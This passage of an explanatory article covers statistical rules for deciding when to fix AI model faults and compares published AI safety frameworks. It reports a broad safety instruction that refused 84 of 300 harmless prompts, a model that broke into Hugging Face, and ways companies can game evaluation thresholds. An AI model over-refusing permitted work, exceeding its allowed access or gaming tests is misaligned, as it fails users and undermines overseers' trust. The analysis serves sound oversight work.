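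This is one of ten serious flags that staff retested that month. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 20% false discovery rate gives a cutoff of 0.02 for the smallest p-value among the ten, so the flag passes. If the company had pooled these ten with 290 minor flags that turned out to be nothing, that cutoff would have been 0.0007, and if this flag was the strongest result, the company would have dismissed a real danger. Correcting separately within each severity class prevents minor flags from lowering the cutoff for serious ones.

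Staff draft two possible fixes. One is a broad instruction to be cautious about chemicals, and the other lists the common products that people must not mix. They run the unchanged model and both patched versions on fresh prompts. These include harmless neighbors, as in PatchBench, such as questions about mixing vinegar with baking soda. They also include unrelated tasks that nobody used while writing the fixes:

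| Test | Unchanged | Broad instruction | Narrow instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to 300 risky prompts | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals of 300 harmless neighbors | 3 | 84 | 5 |
| Unrelated tasks solved, of 500 | 431 | 428 | 430 |

Comparing each fix with the unchanged model on the same new prompts prevents regression to the mean from making either fix look better than it is. With zero failures in 300, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, compared with 3.7% before, so e is probably between 0.7 and 1. The company uses 0.9.

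Suppose the chatbot gets 30,000 harmless cleaning questions a month, and the company judges a month of the fault to be as bad as 10,000 needless refusals. In units of 1,000 refusals, L is 10. The broad instruction would cause about 8,100 extra refusals a month, so its C is 8.1 and its threshold is 90%. The narrow instruction would cause about 200, so its C is 0.2 and its threshold is about 2%.

Both fixes pass the threshold because p is 97%, but the net benefit is about 0.6 units for the broad fix and 8.5 for the narrow one. The developer should compare the possible fixes instead of taking the first one that passes. The narrowest fix isn't always best. If L were 1,000, a broad fix that removed even a few percentage points more of the harm would be better, despite the extra refusals.

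Refusals rose from three to five with the narrow instruction, which could easily be due to chance. But the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the fix is harmless. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which is about measuring how much models help people do harm, recommends an equivalence test for results like this. The tester decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. Here the increase could plausibly be as large as 2.2 percentage points. The fix would pass if the company had set a limit of 3 points, but with a limit of 2 points, the company would need to test more prompts.

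The company releases the fix to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Before starting, it decides to withdraw the instruction if the model refuses more than 15 of the first 500 harmless cleaning questions. If the true refusal rate is 1.7%, as in the test, this rule gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the rate in real use is 5%, the rule catches the problem about 98% of the time.

Rolling back would also bring back the dangerous advice, so the temporary warning stays until the last stage ends. Staff then record the outcome and set a date to check whether the model still needs the instruction, since the next model may have learned not to recommend the mixture.

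### Containment before confirmation

When a report describes a severe hazard, such as a model giving working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer temporarily blocks that group of requests before confirming the report. A three-day block does much less harm than a permanent one, and it gives the developer time to find out whether the instructions work and what a narrower filter would look like.

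The block needs an end date, and anyone who wants to extend it should have to give a reason. Otherwise a precaution can outlast the evidence for it, as the US warnings on menopausal hormones did. But the block shouldn't expire automatically while a real fault is unresolved.

OpenAI handled a severe flag this way in August 2026, although the flag concerned a model's abilities rather than a single failure. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On August 18, it described stronger monitoring and security for its research systems, partly in response to a separate incident in which another of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

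By September 1, the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed the first public warning by more than three weeks. One correct early alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are right, but because the threshold for severe harm is low, the policy would still be sensible even if most of them were wrong.

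A legal duty to correct, such as the one in Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, overrides the calculation once it applies. The formula can still help a provider choose which correction to make.

### What current frameworks require

The published safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a chatbot's advice on drains. But they show how far regulators and companies have gone in setting numerical rules for acting on test results.

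The EU's Code of Practice is the most explicit about statistics. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company's risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. The safety margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around its safeguards, but the Code leaves the size of the margin to the company. Measure 4.2 requires a company to act when a risk is unacceptable or when the company can foresee that it soon will be.

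Appendix 3 of the Code requires rigorous evaluations. The glossary's examples of rigor include using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power, but it sets no values for any of them. The appendix also requires companies to test whether their safeguards work as planned, whether people can get around them, and whether they are likely to keep working, but it doesn't require companies to test what else a safeguard changes.

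Under the Code's recital on proportionality, the effort put into assessing and mitigating a risk should match its size, which fits a threshold that depends on L. The recital on precaution gives weight to risks for which the data are too poor for a complete assessment, which in the formula means using a cautious p and an average L that includes the worst outcomes. The two recitals conflict only if a developer treats weak evidence of a severe harm as evidence of a small harm.

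METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, has more numbers. One tier covers models that can succeed half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. For biological weapons, the developer must verify that red-teamers can't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards in general, in thousands of hours of work. This is a demanding test of whether a fix works, but the template's tiers for hacking and biological weapons don't limit how many harmless requests the fix may block. METR notes that the template isn't necessarily its idea of the best framework.

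Anthropic has moved away from fixed test thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, states that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy instead calls on developers to make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, does have a number. A model crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

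Anthropic also promises to explain in its regular risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The company could include the harm done by a safeguard in that assessment, but the policy doesn't require it to measure that harm.

Google's framework uses alert thresholds, which should warn the company before a model reaches a critical level of ability. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, not an automatic fix, much as drug regulators separate a signal from the response to it. The framework also comes closest to considering the side effects of fixes. It says mitigations and their effects should be "assessed holistically" and be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation," but it doesn't specify a test for this.

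OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of ability in words and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A group of senior staff judges what is sufficient. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Framework | Statistical or numerical criteria | Safety margin | What the developer must check about a fix |
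|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Sample size, significance and power as examples, without values | Required, size left to the company | Whether it works, resists attack and will last |
| METR's template | 50% success on eight-hour hacking tasks | Larger when uncertainty is greater | Whether red-teamers can get past it |
| Anthropic | Doubled rate of AI progress | A "strong argument" instead of a set margin | How effective it is, plus an overall judgment of risks and benefits |
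| Google | Alert thresholds | A buffer below the critical level | How effective it is, plus a "holistic" look at its effects |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels, defined in words | "Cannot rule out" was enough to act on in August 2026 | Whether it sufficiently minimizes severe harm |

None of the five frameworks limits how many harmless requests a fix may block. This omission is partly excusable, because for a risk like a biological weapon, L is so large that C rarely changes the decision. But C still matters when choosing between two filters that block weapon requests equally well, and companies often use the same filters and training methods for much smaller risks.

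*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes the kind of numerical standards that the frameworks lack. Because missing a catastrophic risk is worse than raising a false alarm, it recommends at least 95% power at the 5% significance level to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also recommends using lenient corrections for multiple tests and reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

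That much power doesn't require a large test. The 100-prompt test described earlier has 84% power to detect a failure rate of 7% when the limit is 2%. Doubling it to 200 prompts and flagging the model at eight or more failures raises the power to 97%, with a false-alarm rate just under 5%.

### Gaming the threshold

A company that doesn't want to fix something can keep almost any flag below a threshold. It can run a test too small to confirm the fault, choose a lenient grader, exaggerate the fix's drawbacks, or split one serious fault into ten minor ones. It can also repeat a test until the model passes. If a test catches a real fault 80% of the time, a team that runs it three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean result to report.

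Under Google's framework, the response to an alert may also include updating the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the original buffer was too wide, but it also allows a company to decide that a threshold was wrong just after its model has crossed it.

Preregistration makes several of these tricks harder. Before running a test, staff write down the prompts or how they will choose them, the sample size, the graders, the pass mark and what they will do with each result. If every run is logged automatically, reviewers can see whether staff reported the first test or the third. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls preregistration essential, partly because the results can influence whether a company releases a model. Preregistration can't prevent a company from registering a weak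 test, so someone outside the team has to review the plan as well as the result.

Companies also train models to do well on tests they know about. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, notes that the safety benchmark AILuminate mixes public and private prompts to prevent this. A developer can similarly hide the confirmation prompts from the engineers who write the fix.

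Outside reviewers can check the estimates of L and C, which are easier to skew than a failure count. The EU Code requires independent evaluators for most new models that pose systemic risks, unless the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and guarantees a full review only when both a model can greatly speed up AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

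Reviewers should look at dismissed flags too, since a company that wants to avoid fixes will hide its faults there. If a reviewer retests 30 randomly chosen dismissals and finds no real faults, up to about 10% of the dismissed flags could still be real. That may be acceptable for formatting errors but not for dangerous advice, where the reviewer should retest many more dismissals.

The objection is hardest to answer for catastrophic harms. No one has good data on L, and the people estimating it may want to release the model. NASA made a series of plausible judgments about the shuttle's damaged seals before the Challenger disaster. For a short list of such hazards, the company should not use the formula to decide each case. It can commit in advance to contain any credible flag on the list and to let only an outside reviewer close the case. The formula gives much the same answer, because its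 threshold for p is 0.5% or less for these hazards, which is usually smaller than the error in anyone's estimate of p.

A rule to fix every flag would not stop gaming either. A team could run fewer tests, and nobody outside it would know there was anything to review.
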